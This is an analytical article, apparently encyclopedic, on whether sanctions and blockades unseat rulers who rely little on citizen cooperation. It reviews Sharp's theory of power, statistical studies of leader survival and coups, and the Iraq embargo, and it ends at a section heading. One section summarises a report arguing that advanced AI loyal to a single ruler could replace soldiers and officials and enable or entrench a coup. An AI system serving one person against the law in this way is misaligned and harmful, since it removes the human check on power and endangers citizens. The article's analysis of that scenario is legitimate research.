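# Economic sanctions and blockades against regimes that need little citizen cooperation

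## How sanctions are meant to unseat rulers, and which regimes need little from their citizens

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, travel or aid that one state or group of states, the sender, imposes on another, the target, to change what its government does or who governs it. The economist Gary Clyde Hufbauer defines them as a government's deliberate withdrawal, or threat of withdrawal, of customary trade or financial relations. "Customary" means the level that trade and finance would probably have reached without the sanctions. *Economic Sanctions* (Krulikowski 2024), a US International Trade Commission briefing, lists banning trade, stopping payments and ending economic aid as typical measures. Some lawyers use the word only for measures adopted by the United Nations or another multilateral body, though ordinary usage also covers measures taken outside such bodies.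 *Before the Invasion* explains that the European Union often speaks of "restrictive measures" when it acts on its own because of this narrower legal usage.

An embargo is a legal ban on all trade with a target, or on trade in named goods. The sender's own courts and customs officers enforce it, so it binds only the people and firms they can reach. In a blockade, armed forces physically intercept the target's trade, including trade with countries that never joined any embargo. International law treats this as an act of war. An export control bans the sale of particular goods or technology to named users or countries, or requires a licence for it, and can leave the rest of the trade between two countries untouched.

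The Adam Smith Institute's *What Makes Sanctions Effective?* lists the aims of sanctions as coercing a target into a new policy, constraining what it can do, deterring it or others, signalling a position, and punishing a breach of international norms. Removing a ruler is the extreme case of coercion. It is awkward because a ruler who gives up his office has nothing left to bargain for and may face prison or death, whereas one who gives up a weapons programme can stay in power. The state imposing sanctions therefore usually needs somebody else to remove him.

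### Punishment and denial

Pressure on a ruler can work in two ways, and the theory of deterrence has a compact way of separating them. Schaub (2009) describes an adversary who compares the expected value of complying with that of defying. Call the benefit of defiance *B*, its cost *C*, and the value of complying *V*. The adversary defies as long as

$$B - C > V.$$

Sanctions that work by punishment raise *C* by causing economic pain so that people in the target country demand change. Sanctions that work by denial lower *B* by withholding the things the regime needs in order to act, regardless of what anyone in the country wants.

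When the demand is that the ruler leave, *V* is about as low as it can be, and no plausible amount of economic pain will make him prefer leaving. Punishment then has to work on other people, who have a different *V*. Denial does not depend on anyone's preferences. If the riot police have no fuel for their trucks, the ruler is weaker even if he has not changed his mind. Many measures both punish and deny. An oil embargo, for example, stops buses as well as police trucks.

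Punishment and denial both appear in the policy debate over Russia. *Down But Not Out*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues for treating sanctions as economic containment that weakens Russian power, which is close to denial, rather than as punishment for past behaviour. Most hopes of unseating a ruler, though, have rested on punishment, and therefore on how people respond to it.

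### Three human channels

The first way sanctions are meant to unseat a ruler is through popular unrest. Sanctions cut imports and export earnings, prices rise, and jobs disappear. People blame the government, and enough of them protest or strike at the same time that the ruler gives way or falls. He can interrupt this by rationing food and fuel so that the shortage falls on people who already opposed him, or by arresting organisers before a crowd forms. He can also blame the countries that imposed the sanctions, with some justification. The political scientist Robert Pape thinks this last obstacle is the main one. According to *The Sanctions Dud*, a summary of his work in The Wilson Quarterly, he argues that nationalism makes people willing to endure a great deal, and that outside pressure is more likely to strengthen a ruler's legitimacy than to weaken it.

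The second channel runs through elites such as business owners, senior officials and party bosses. They lose foreign accounts, markets and travel, conclude that they would do better under someone else, and either press the ruler to change course or withdraw their support. Just after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2022) hoped that sanctions could show Russia's elites and society the consequences of Vladimir Putin's ambitions, and that falling living standards could in turn weaken his base. But sanctions also give the ruler favours to hand out. Once imports are scarce, an import licence is worth more, and he decides who gets one. He can also confiscate the property of anyone who wavers. A businessman whose foreign assets the sender has frozen may have nowhere to defect to.

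The third channel is the security forces, meaning police, soldiers, intelligence officers and militias. Sanctions drain the treasury and pay loses its value. Some men whose own families are queuing for bread then refuse orders to fire on people in a queue. A ruler can guard against this by paying these men first, in food or hard currency if necessary, recruiting them from groups that expect to suffer if he falls, keeping several rival forces that watch one another, or bringing in foreigners.

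The other two channels usually depend on the security forces too. A large crowd unseats a ruler if the guards stand aside, and a palace faction needs at least some troops. A ruler who keeps the security forces obedient can therefore stay in power after losing the goodwill of the population and much of the elite.

### Why rulers depend on obedience

The fullest account of that dependence comes from Gene Sharp, an American theorist of nonviolent resistance whose handbooks circulated among opposition movements in many countries. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, starts from the observation that a ruler has no political power of his own. It reaches him from outside, from six sources:

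- authority, or the belief that he has a right to rule
- human resources, the number of people who obey and help him
- the skills and knowledge of those people
- intangible factors such as habits of obedience or a shared ideology
- material resources: property, money, transport, communications
- the punishments he can inflict

Each source depends on somebody's cooperation. Citizen cooperation here means the taxes, labour, obedience and staffing that a ruler must obtain from the population. Sharp argues that even compelling people to provide these takes cooperation, because someone has to do the compelling. In a passage reproduced by the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (2016), he counts the ruler's paid "helpers" and agents among the subjects on whom the ruler depends. They can carry out repression slowly or carelessly, and they can mutiny. Sharp adds that a ruler needs more such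 help as his control becomes more extensive and detailed, which would mean that a police state needs an unusually large staff.

In *From Dictatorship to Democracy*, Sharp (1993) illustrates the argument with a fourteenth-century Chinese fable. An old man lives off a troop of monkeys, who gather fruit in the mountains every day and must each give him a tenth. He flogs those who don't. One day a small monkey asks whether the old man planted the trees. He did not. That night the monkeys break down the stockade and leave with his stores, and he starves.

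In the same book, Sharp wrote that dictatorships last mainly because of how power is distributed inside the country, and that embargoes and boycotts can help greatly when they support a strong internal resistance. He also thought that foreign states were unlikely to act at all without such a resistance. This seems wrong as a general rule, because states have kept up embargoes on North Korea for decades with no visible organised resistance there. But his view that embargoes help when they support a strong internal resistance still sets a demanding condition for all three human channels.

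Sharp's theory has a gap that matters more for automated regimes. In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a sympathetic review, Martin (1989) objects that dividing society into rulers and subjects leaves out structures such as bureaucracy, capitalism and technology. Whether people can withdraw their support depends partly on the equipment around them. A community that can feed and shelter itself can hold out longer, and telephones are more useful to resisters than television. Martin concedes that technology could fit into Sharp's category of material resources, though only as an afterthought. In the fable, which has the same gap, the old man starves because he has no other source of fruit.

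### Two ways of needing less

Rulers also need less from their citizens when their money comes from outside the tax system. A government that sells oil or minerals, or lives on foreign aid, can pay its officials without taxing many citizens, and it needs only a small part of the workforce to keep the revenue coming. Governments that draw revenue directly from resources become less accountable than those that must tax, a result political scientists call the resource curse. But rulers who rely on such income depend on foreign buyers or donors, and statistical studies have found them more exposed to sanctions.

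An oil state can pay its police out of oil revenue, but it still has to find thousands of people willing to watch, arrest and shoot, and they can refuse. Automated coercion, meaning surveillance, identification, punishment or force carried out by machines with few human operators, would reduce this dependence. It would affect three of the sources of power on Sharp's list: human resources, skills and the power to punish. If it worked well enough, authority and habit would matter less as well, because a ruler needs people to believe in his right to rule mostly when he needs them to do things.

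A poor state with a good camera network still needs its farmers and taxpayers, and a rich state without cameras needs a large police force. Sanctions that rely on turning people against a ruler are hardest to make work when the ruler has both wealth and cameras.

### How far machines have taken over coercion

Coercion involves at least four tasks. Someone has to detect that an act of defiance has happened or is coming, identify who is behind it, decide what to do about that person, and use force if the person does not submit. Automation has gone much further in detection and identification than in the use of force.

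The best recent survey of the evidence is *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026, *Journal of Democracy*). Automated detection works where the cues are predictable. Filters catch banned phrases, and after the 2022 protests Iran installed street cameras with AI software to spot women without the compulsory head covering. Detection works poorly on plans that nobody has yet carried out. Women also kept defying the dress code in front of the cameras, so detecting offences was evidently not enough to enforce the code.

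Identification is more advanced, at least when the state already has a suspect or a photograph on file. Moscow's metro surveillance system picked out the activist Nikolay Glukhin over a one-man demonstration in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that the use of facial recognition without strict safeguards had violated his privacy. Masks, umbrellas, laser pointers and face paint have all given such systems trouble, but a state can often identify a particular person with very few staff.

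China's Health Code during the pandemic is the clearest example of automated decision-making. Software gave each person a green, yellow or red status without an official having to consider each case, and a change of colour could stop someone from travelling, entering public places or leaving home. This also reduced the need for force, since a person turned away by a ticket gate does not need to be arrested. But officials still controlled the software. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest over their frozen savings. When protests against the lockdowns spread to several cities that November, the government dropped most of the controls within weeks, which suggests that the system had relied heavily on people's cooperation.

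Machines have replaced the fewest people in the use of force. In January 2026 Iran faced its largest protests since 1979, in all 31 provinces. The cameras had not prevented the uprising, and the government put it down, Anastasopoulos and Lian write, with live ammunition and foreign Shia militias. More than thirty thousand people may have died. Using foreign fighters is an older way for a government to need less from its own citizens. Machines do not make arrests or clear streets in any of the article's three cases. Three countries are a small sample, and the two scholars chose them to show the limits of the technology, but for now the third human channel still seems to depend on people.

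### Replacing the people who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end rulers' dependence on other people. The report was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, and it starts from a premise close to Sharp's. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power. Sufficiently advanced AI would make it feasible to replace all these people with systems loyal to one person. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force, because machines could do the strikers' work, and the ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him to power.

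The report is mainly about how someone might seize a state, including a democracy, but its argument also applies to a dictator who wants to keep one, in some respects more easily. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect that in a democracy there would be pressure to make military AI obey the law before it obeys the head of state. In a personalist regime, where one man controls offices and policy, it is hard to see who would apply that pressure. The ruler also would not need to automate his forces completely. The report notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. By the same reasoning, a ruler who can use machines to replace half his security forces can keep the more loyal half.

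The claim depends on AI that outperforms top human experts in the relevant fields and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought says this is far beyond the systems of 2025, but adds that many researchers and industry leaders think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. It also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 once factories produce the robots at scale. That estimate is little help in judging whether robots could hold a street against a crowd.

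Anastasopoulos and Lian are much more doubtful about automated control. Any system that predicts who is dangerous has to set a threshold. If the ruler sets it low, the system sweeps up innocent people, who resent it. If he sets it high, real opponents slip through. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and the rarity of real opponents makes it severe. Suppose one person in ten thousand is a genuine threat and a model is right 99 percent of the time about threats and innocents alike. In a population of a million there are 100 threats, of whom the model catches 99. It also flags one percent of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999 innocents. About one flag in a hundred is correct. In general, if *b* is the share of real threats in the population, *s* the share of them that the model catches, and *f* the share of innocents it flags by mistake, then the proportion of flags that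 are correct is

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

Human checking helps, but if an analyst spends an hour on each of those roughly ten thousand alerts, going through the list once takes about five working years and cancels much of the saving in staff.

Their claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic is too strong. The trade-off between the two kinds of error remains at any level of accuracy, but the proportion of correct flags depends on *f*. If a model wrongly flagged one innocent person in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, about half of its flags would be correct. Their other reasons look more durable. People who know what the system flags avoid it by leaving their phones at home, inventing new slang or meeting in person. Officials whose careers depend on the numbers adjust them. A model trained on such data therefore reflects past behaviour as local officials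 chose to report it.

Using the dilemma as a reply to Forethought has a further difficulty. Wrongly accusing ten thousand people harms a ruler because they and their relatives may stop cooperating, and because someone has to arrest them. A ruler who needed little cooperation would worry less about the first problem. If machines could also make the arrests, the second would shrink too, and he could set the threshold low and accept the errors. The two works therefore disagree less than they seem to, because one concerns prediction by the systems governments have now, while the other concerns much more capable systems that also replace the men who carry out orders. The outcome depends almost entirely on whether machines can take over the fourth task, the use of force. On that question, the evidence so far supports the sceptics about the present but settles little about the next decade.

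Even if a ruler partly replaced his citizens' cooperation with machines, his power would still come from outside his person, as Sharp argues. More of it would come from cameras, processors, drones, batteries and software updates, and from the few technicians who keep them running. Most states do not make all of these themselves. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that a handful of firms, Nvidia above all, dominate the production of advanced chips. This makes chip production a chokepoint, a stage of supply with so few producers that they can cut a target off. Cheap cameras and small drones have many more makers, and banned goods also reach their targets through smugglers, middlemen and friendly governments.

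Unpaid soldiers can also change sides overnight and take their weapons with them, whereas drones without spare parts stop flying one by one as their parts wear out. Denial might therefore work more reliably than punishment against such a ruler, but much more slowly. This leaves open whether a ruler who needs fewer people at home needs more from suppliers abroad, and whether the country imposing sanctions can stop those suppliers.

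## Do sanctions shorten autocrats' rule? The statistical evidence

The most commonly quoted figure is that sanctions succeed about one time in three. It comes from Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who scored cases going back to the First World War in successive editions of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. Attempts to destabilise a regime succeeded at roughly the same rate. That would be a respectable record for a policy short of war, but it depends on what they counted as a success.

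*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* scores each case from one to four on how far the sender got what it had asked for and, separately, on how much the sanctions contributed to that result. It multiplies the two scores and counts a product of nine or more as a success, so a case needs at least a three on both scales. Sanctions can score a three without being the main cause, even if the sender was also paying opposition parties or arming rebels, as senders often do when they want to bring down a government.

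In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Pape re-examined the 40 successes that the 1990 edition had claimed among 115 cases. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the sender's demands, did so after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no more credible explanation existed. Five cases met all three conditions. He thought force had settled 18 of the others, and he found no concession in eight. Six were trade disputes, which he did not count as political coercion, and three were too unclear to judge. His count lowered the success rate from about 34 percent to under 5 percent.

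Much of this gap comes from how each side treats force. The US Congress banned trade with Idi Amin's Uganda in 1978, and the Tanzanian army drove him out the next year. If lost coffee sales left Amin short of money for his soldiers, the ban helped, and Hufbauer's method can count that as a contribution. Under Pape's test, the Tanzanian army better explains Amin's fall, so the ban gets no credit. Elliott replied to Pape that sanctions and force often work together, so treating them as rival explanations understates the effect of sanctions. That is a fair point about causes, but a figure closer to Pape's is more useful to a government that wants to know whether sanctions will remove a ruler without a war.

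Neither count has a comparison group. Autocrats also fall without sanctions, and some kinds fall often. At the rates given below, a military ruler under no sanctions has about a two in three chance of losing office within five years. If five-year sanctions campaigns against military rulers succeeded one time in three, that would be below the rate without sanctions and would not show that sanctions helped remove them.

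### Comparing rulers with and without sanctions

Later researchers dealt with this by treating each year of a leader's rule as one observation. They recorded whether sanctions were in force that year and whether the leader lost office. They then estimated how much the risk of losing office differed between years with and without sanctions, after adjusting for factors such as national income and the leader's time in power.

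Marinov (2005), in *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, found in a large panel of countries that leaders under sanctions were more likely to lose power. He also argued that destabilisation is necessary for any successful coercion, even over matters smaller than who governs, because a leader who wants to stay in office will concede only if resisting endangers his position. On this view, senders may have gained more from sanctions than the success rates suggest, since sanctions can threaten a leader's position without removing him. The effect was somewhat larger in democracies than in autocracies, which is unsurprising because voters can remove a government without having to overcome its police.

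Amanda Licht studied the same question in *Hazards or Hassles* (2017) but accounted for how precarious each leader's position already was, and she estimated a smaller effect. If senders tend to sanction leaders who are already in trouble, some of the leaders who fall after being sanctioned would have fallen anyway.

### Where the ruler's money comes from

*Dealing with Tyranny* (2010), by Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright, is the study that bears most directly on rulers who need little from their citizens. They analysed 2,807 country-years of authoritarian rule between 1960 and 1997. Across all autocracies, they found that sanctions had no average effect on whether the ruler stayed in power. They then separated the regimes into three types: personalist regimes, with which they grouped monarchies; single-party regimes, where a party controls offices and policy; and military regimes, where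 a group of officers decides who rules.

The table gives their estimated yearly chance that a ruler loses power. The last two columns carry those rates forward over ten years.

| Type of regime | Yearly risk, no sanctions | Yearly risk, sanctions | Ten-year risk, no sanctions | Ten-year risk, sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalist and monarchy | 4.27% | 9.29% | 35% | 62% |
| Single-party | 6.07% | 5.62% | 47% | 44% |
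| Military | 19.20% | 12.19% | 88% | 73% |

If *q* is the yearly risk, a ruler gets through one year with probability 1 − *q* and through ten with probability (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself ten times. The chance that he falls at some point in the decade is therefore

$$R_{10} = 1 - (1-q)^{10}.$$

For a personalist ruler under sanctions, the ten-year risk of losing power is 1 − 0.9071¹⁰, or about 62 percent. This calculation unrealistically assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the sanctions stay in place throughout. Rulers tend to be most vulnerable early on, before they have removed their rivals, and traders find ways round sanctions over time, so the true ten-year gap is probably smaller than the one between 35 and 62 percent.

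Even so, the difference for personalist rulers is large. If the yearly risk of losing office stayed constant, half of them would be out of office after about 16 years without sanctions and about seven years with them. Sanctions are still a slow way to remove a ruler, since one with a 9.29 percent yearly risk has a better than 90 percent chance of staying in office through any given year.

In the rows for single-party and military regimes, sanctions are associated with a lower risk of the ruler losing power, the opposite of what the sender wants. Escribà-Folch and Wright conclude that sanctions have little effect on the ruler's survival in either type. The seven-point fall for military rulers would be a large protective effect if real, but military regimes tend to be brief and unstable, and it would be unwise to base an argument on that number.

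"Dealing with Tyranny" (Escribà-Folch and Wright, 2010) explains why sanctions threaten some autocrats more than others by how their regimes raise money. Personalist rulers and monarchs buy support with patronage, much of it funded by foreign aid and taxes on trade, and sanctions reduce both. Single-party and military governments usually have an administration capable of taxing the domestic economy, so when outside income falls they raise more tax at home and shift spending towards buying off important groups and repression.

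Escribà-Folch and Wright note that a personalist ruler's revenue comes from abroad and that collecting it needs no cooperation from citizens. Running a customs post at the main port and an account for aid transfers takes very few people. So the rulers who least needed their populations for money were the ones whom sanctions endangered most, which is nearly the opposite of what Sharp's theory might suggest. These rulers had reduced their dependence on their subjects by relying on foreigners, who could stop paying.

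Oil complicates the argument because it is also external revenue, yet in later work (2015) Escribà-Folch and Wright found that oil income made dictatorships of every type resilient to sanctions. This is probably because an oil exporter can usually find another buyer, at a discount if necessary. *Sanctions Effectiveness, Development and Regime Type* (Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti 2026, first published in 2023) gives some support to this explanation. It covers 309 sanctions episodes between 1990 and 2018 and treats aid suspensions as a separate category. Wealth helped autocracies resist economic sanctions but did not protect them against aid suspensions. A country that loses trade can look for other trading partners and illicit routes, but few governments step in to replace a donor.

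Outside income is a weakness, then, when it is hard to replace. Iraq's ruler kept earning money from smuggling during the embargo of the 1990s, while Iran lost oil income in 2026 because a navy was stopping the ships. The cross-country data contain many leaky embargoes and very few blockades, so they probably understate what happens when a sender actually cuts off the money.

The studies reach different conclusions about some types of regime. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti found monarchies and single-party states among the most resistant targets, whereas Escribà-Folch and Wright had grouped monarchies with personalist regimes as vulnerable. This may be partly because Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti measured whether the target complied with the sender's demands, while Escribà-Folch and Wright measured whether the ruler lost office. A king can refuse every demand and still be overthrown. Dursun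 Peksen, in *Autocracies and Economic Sanctions*, also studied concessions, and found military and single-party regimes less willing to make them than democracies, and personalist regimes about as willing. All three studies found that single-party states are hard targets.

### What a ruler does with less money

Lost revenue does not directly reduce a ruler's power, because the ruler chooses who bears the loss. Oechslin (2013) notes that rulers under pressure often cut public goods and services, and cites evidence from Escribà-Folch and Wright that personal rulers usually make deep cuts in productive spending such as capital goods and public employment. When Zimbabwe's ruler was threatened with sanctions in February 2002, he promised to speed up and widen the economic policies that were already ruining the country. This is a problem for punishment as a strategy, because the suffering the sender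 intended comes partly from the ruler saving money at the population's expense.

In *International Economic Sanctions Against a Dictator* (2004), William Kaempfer, Anton Lowenberg and William Mertens built on the economist Ronald Wintrobe's model of a dictator who stays in power by buying loyalty and repression out of a limited budget. Sanctions shrink the budget, so he can afford less of both, but they also raise the value of the trading privileges he hands out, and with it the reward for loyalty. Kaempfer, Lowenberg and Mertens concluded that damaging sanctions can weaken the opposition unless it is already organised well enough to gain from the pressure, a condition much like the one Sharp had already reached.

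### Coups and unrest

Escribà-Folch and Wright found that in personalist regimes, sanctions raised the chance of both regular exits from office and irregular ones, such as coups. Pascal Langer, an economist at Trier University, later studied coups alone in *Western Sanctions and Coups d’État* (2024), using data on 156 countries from 1972 to 2013. The data cover 5,219 country-years and include 183 coups, or about 3.5 per 100 country-years. Of these coups, 86 succeeded.

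Langer's results depend a good deal on which factors he controls for. With mainly economic controls, sanctions by the United States or European countries were associated with a rise of 2.0 percentage points in the annual chance of a coup. When he added political conditions such as civil conflict, human rights and the level of democracy, the estimate fell to 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Langer treats these estimates as upper and lower bounds, which seems fair. The first may overstate the effect because political turmoil both attracts sanctions and causes coups. The second may understate it because sanctions can also cause turmoil, and controlling for turmoil removes that part of their effect.

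The evidence is clearer for the years after the Cold War. Between 1992 and 2013, sanctions raised the yearly chance of a coup attempt by 1.7 percentage points with all the controls included, and by 3.6 points among non-democracies. They raised the chance of a successful coup by 2.1 points. This is oddly larger than the 1.7-point estimate, since every successful coup is also an attempt, but the two estimates come from different samples and have wide margins of error, so the difference probably means nothing.

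Langer reads his results as showing that personalist regimes are especially prone to coups under sanctions, because the post-Cold War effect loses its significance when he drops those regimes from the data. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because dropping them lowers the estimate from 1.7 points to 1.0, a change well within the margin of error, and the effect also loses significance when he drops single-party regimes. A later version of the paper, *International Sanctions and Coups d’État*, extended the data to 158 countries and to 2019 and again found the effect concentrated in authoritarian regimes, this time in personalist and military ones. In the older data of Escribà-Folch and Wright, however, sanctions appeared to protect military rulers. Either the effect on military regimes depends on the period, or nobody has measured it very well yet.

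In the earlier version, Langer estimated that sanctions raised the chance of a coup by 4.2 points at the start and that this effect shrank by about 0.7 points a year, which would bring it to zero after roughly six years. In the later version, the estimated first-year effect is 7.8 points. If the danger to a ruler comes early and then fades, his officers are presumably reacting to the initial shock or to the signal that powerful foreigners want him gone. A ruler who has survived five years of sanctions is therefore probably past the greatest risk that they will lead his officers to act against him.

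There is less cross-country evidence on mass protest. Farzanegan and Gutmann (2025) studied how Iran responded to sudden increases in the intensity of sanctions, holding economic performance and oil revenue constant. The risk of internal conflict rose because of civil disorder and terrorism, while the risk of civil war did not change. They suggest that sanctions may therefore be able to destabilise a regime without setting off a major war. However, Iran's government outlasted every one of these shocks with its security forces intact.

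### Sanctions on the ruler's inner circle

Those imposing sanctions have increasingly targeted individuals near the top with asset freezes and travel bans, hoping that these individuals will desert the ruler and that ordinary people will be spared. The most careful treatment of how this might work is a formal model in Wong, Grauvogel and Marinov (2026), *Targeted Sanctions Against Authoritarian Elites*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. In the model, a ruler decides how much power to give an elite that carries out repression for him. More power makes the elite better at both putting down an uprising and staging a coup.

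The elite may be loyal, in which case it always serves. The ruler thinks this has probability *p*. Otherwise it is opportunistic, and picks whichever of three options pays best:

$$\text{walk away: } \gamma \qquad\quad \text{stage a coup: } c\,x\,\alpha \qquad\quad \text{serve: } (a+bx)(\beta-s)$$

Here γ is what the elite can earn outside the government, α is the prize of a successful coup, and *cx* is the chance that a coup succeeds. If the elite serves, the regime survives a mass uprising with probability *a* + *bx*, where *a* is what the regime can manage without the elite's help. The elite then receives the rewards of office β, less the cost of sanctions *s*. Sanctions thus make serving less attractive, and above a breaking point

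$$s^{*} = \beta - \frac{\gamma}{a + b\gamma/(c\alpha)}$$

no opportunist will serve, whatever power the ruler offers.

In the article's worked example, opportunists in the elite leave the ruler once sanctions pass 0.57, on a scale where the rewards of office are 1. With no sanctions, he gives the elite 40% of the power he could give them and has a 60% chance of survival. If he thinks the elite has only a 30% chance of being loyal, he takes power away from them as sanctions rise so that they cannot overthrow him, but this also makes them worse at repression. Once the opportunists leave, his chance of survival is down to 42%, and all of the added danger comes from popular revolt.

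If the ruler instead thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the elite is loyal, the result changes. Once sanctions pass about 0.22, he does better to gamble and hand the elite all the power. This cuts the chance of a successful uprising from 40 percent to 6, but leaves a 40 percent chance that the elite is opportunistic and removes him, so he survives with a probability of 54 percent. Wong and colleagues point out that a sender hoping for a popular revolution should therefore limit sanctions when the elite is fairly loyal, since severe ones would produce a coup and more repression in the meantime.

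Wong and colleagues illustrate the two cases with Eritrea and Venezuela. Eritrea's leaders fought a war of liberation together and are widely thought to be loyal. Under sanctions from 2009 to 2018 the country had no mass uprising, but some high-ranking generals backed a failed coup in 2013. One expert whom Wong and colleagues interviewed said that the regime had let blacklisted officials smuggle to keep them loyal. In Venezuela, Nicolás Maduro trusted almost nobody, kept removing commanders and ran parallel security services. Several senior figures defected, and large protests broke out in 2019 and 2024. Both histories fit the model reasonably well, but Wong and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and both countries had many other reasons for unrest.

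The model can also be applied to automation, which Wong and colleagues do not discuss. A ruler with machines that watch and punish has a larger *a* and depends less on *b*, the elite's contribution. If *a* rises from 0.4 to 0.8 in the worked example and *b* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the total with a fully empowered elite is unchanged, but machines supply most of it. Sanctions beyond the breaking point then reduce the distrustful ruler's chance of survival only from about 0.86 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.42 before. The breaking point also rises from 0.57 to 0.75, because the elite gains more from serving a ruler who is more likely to survive. Freezing his generals' bank accounts would therefore do him much less harm. Withholding equipment would lower *a* directly, but the model does not include sanctions of that kind.

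### Which rulers attract sanctions

All of the comparisons above are subject to selection bias. Senders do not impose sanctions at random, so sanctioned rulers differ from others in ways that may affect how long they stay in power.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Half of all rulers are shaky, with a 15 percent chance of falling each year, half are secure, with a 3 percent chance, and sanctions have no effect. If senders prefer shaky targets, so that three quarters of sanctioned rulers are shaky but only a quarter of the others are, then 12 percent of sanctioned rulers will fall each year, compared with 6 percent of the others. Sanctions will seem to double the risk, about the size of the effect that Escribà-Folch and Wright report for personalist rulers.

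To address this, they used survival models that correct for selection. The correction first estimates which rulers are likely to attract sanctions, then allows for that when estimating how long they survive. It is only as good as the analyst's account of why senders impose sanctions. But for selection to produce their whole pattern, senders would have to pick out the weak among personalist rulers but not among party leaders or generals, which would be odd. This is some reason to believe the result for personalist rulers, although selection may still have exaggerated it.

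Coups also make the effect of sanctions hard to isolate, because Western governments often impose sanctions after a coup, and a leader who has just seized power faces an unusually high risk of another one. Langer tries to avoid confusing cause and effect by relating each year's coups to the previous year's sanctions. He also found no rise in coup risk in the three years before sanctions began, which supports his analysis.

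There are also biases in the other direction. When a ruler gives in to a threat, the sender doesn't need to impose the sanctions, so any list of imposed sanctions leaves out the easiest cases and includes only rulers who had already decided they could withstand the pressure.

Von Soest (2023) observes in *How Authoritarian Regimes Counter International Sanctions Pressure* that authoritarian states are prime targets of international pressure. Senders do not target them evenly, however. Looking only at sanctions meant to promote democracy, von Soest and Wahman (2015) point out in *Not All Dictators Are Equal* that some of the most repressive autocracies have never faced any, while more competitive authoritarian regimes, which still hold contested elections, have faced them repeatedly. The statistical evidence is therefore most informative about moderately repressive dictatorships. It is much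 less informative about wealthy, tightly controlled states, the most likely to automate their policing, because senders have so often left them alone.

### When the ruler goes and the regime stays

Most of these studies measure leader exit, in which one person loses office. This can happen without regime collapse, which is the end of the governing system. Escribà-Folch and Wright found that regular exits were more common in personalist regimes under sanctions, but these include ordinary handovers, after which the same people may go on governing. In a coup, the new ruler usually comes from the army or the palace and inherits the police and their files. Wong and colleagues cite research finding that illiberal politics tends to continue when soldiers take over after a mass uprising. In Venezuela, the movement Maduro had led still shaped the country's government after US forces captured him in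 January 2026.

A leader's exit may be enough for a government that imposed sanctions because it objected to his foreign policy, but it is a poor measure of success if the aim is to end a system of repression. It would be an even worse measure where much of that system consisted of equipment. An officer who took over a working network of cameras and drones would have little reason to switch it off, and he would need to win over fewer people to use it than if the system relied mainly on personnel.

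### Regimes with machines in place of policemen

None of the regimes in these studies had automated coercion to any significant extent, so nobody can estimate the effect of automation from the data. Escribà-Folch and Wright's data end in 1997, Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti's in 2018, and Langer's latest in 2019. By then a few governments were using facial recognition, but every ruler in the samples still relied on people to make arrests and disperse crowds.

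The closest precedent is the personalist ruler who lived on aid and customs duties. Because he relied on these instead of on his taxpayers, he was more exposed to sanctions. A ruler who replaces his policemen with machines may also be more exposed, since he would depend on foreign suppliers, but the precedent only partly supports this. When the personalist ruler's outside money ran out, he fell because the officers and courtiers he had been paying withdrew their support or turned on him, and automation would make such people less necessary. In the terms of Kaempfer, Lowenberg and Mertens, cheaper repression would also let a ruler buy more of it with whatever budget the sanctions left him.

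A ruler who relies on automation could therefore lose as large a share of his income as the dictators of the 1970s did, but have fewer people around him able to act on that loss. His need for foreign equipment is a separate weakness, since he could not make up for missing parts by raising taxes at home. No cross-country dataset records how long a security force keeps working once foreign equipment stops arriving.

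## Iraq, 1990–2003: a total embargo that disarmed the state and left the ruler in place

The United Nations embargo on Iraq was among the most complete that any dictator has faced, and it lasted almost thirteen years. It began in August 1990, days after Saddam Hussein's army invaded Kuwait, and stopped nearly all trade. A US-led coalition drove the army out early in 1991, but the Security Council kept the embargo in force to make Iraq give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. No resolution required Saddam to leave office. But as Lopez and Cortright (2004) point out in *Foreign Affairs*, Washington refused to lift even part of the embargo in return for partial compliance, and American officials were fairly open about wanting him gone. Saddam therefore had less to gain from complying, even with demands he could have met while staying in power.

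The US Navy organised a multinational Maritime Interception Force to enforce the ban at sea. It searched more than 12,000 vessels in the northern Persian Gulf over ten years. The Security Council had authorised the searches, which gave them a legal basis that a unilateral blockade lacks. No comparable force policed the roads into Jordan, Syria and Turkey.

Iraq pumped around three million barrels of oil a day at its peak before the war, but only about one million a day from 1992 to 1995. According to figures in *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), the report of a UN-appointed inquiry led by the former US central banker Paul Volcker, more than 60 percent of that was put back into the ground, presumably because Iraq had no buyers for it. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* cites an Iraqi Health Ministry estimate that health care funding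 fell by about 90 percent during the 1990s. The embargo was only one cause of the collapse. Income per head had already fallen by 57 percent between 1980 and 1988, during the war with Iran, and coalition bombing in 1991 had damaged the power, water and sewage systems.

The Oil-for-Food Programme relaxed the embargo from 1996. Iraq could sell oil again, at first up to $2 billion in each six-month phase. Buyers paid into a UN-held account, and Iraq could spend the money only on goods the UN approved. Sales under the programme eventually raised $64.2 billion. Iraq still chose its own buyers and suppliers, which gave it an opportunity for fraud.

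### How many people died

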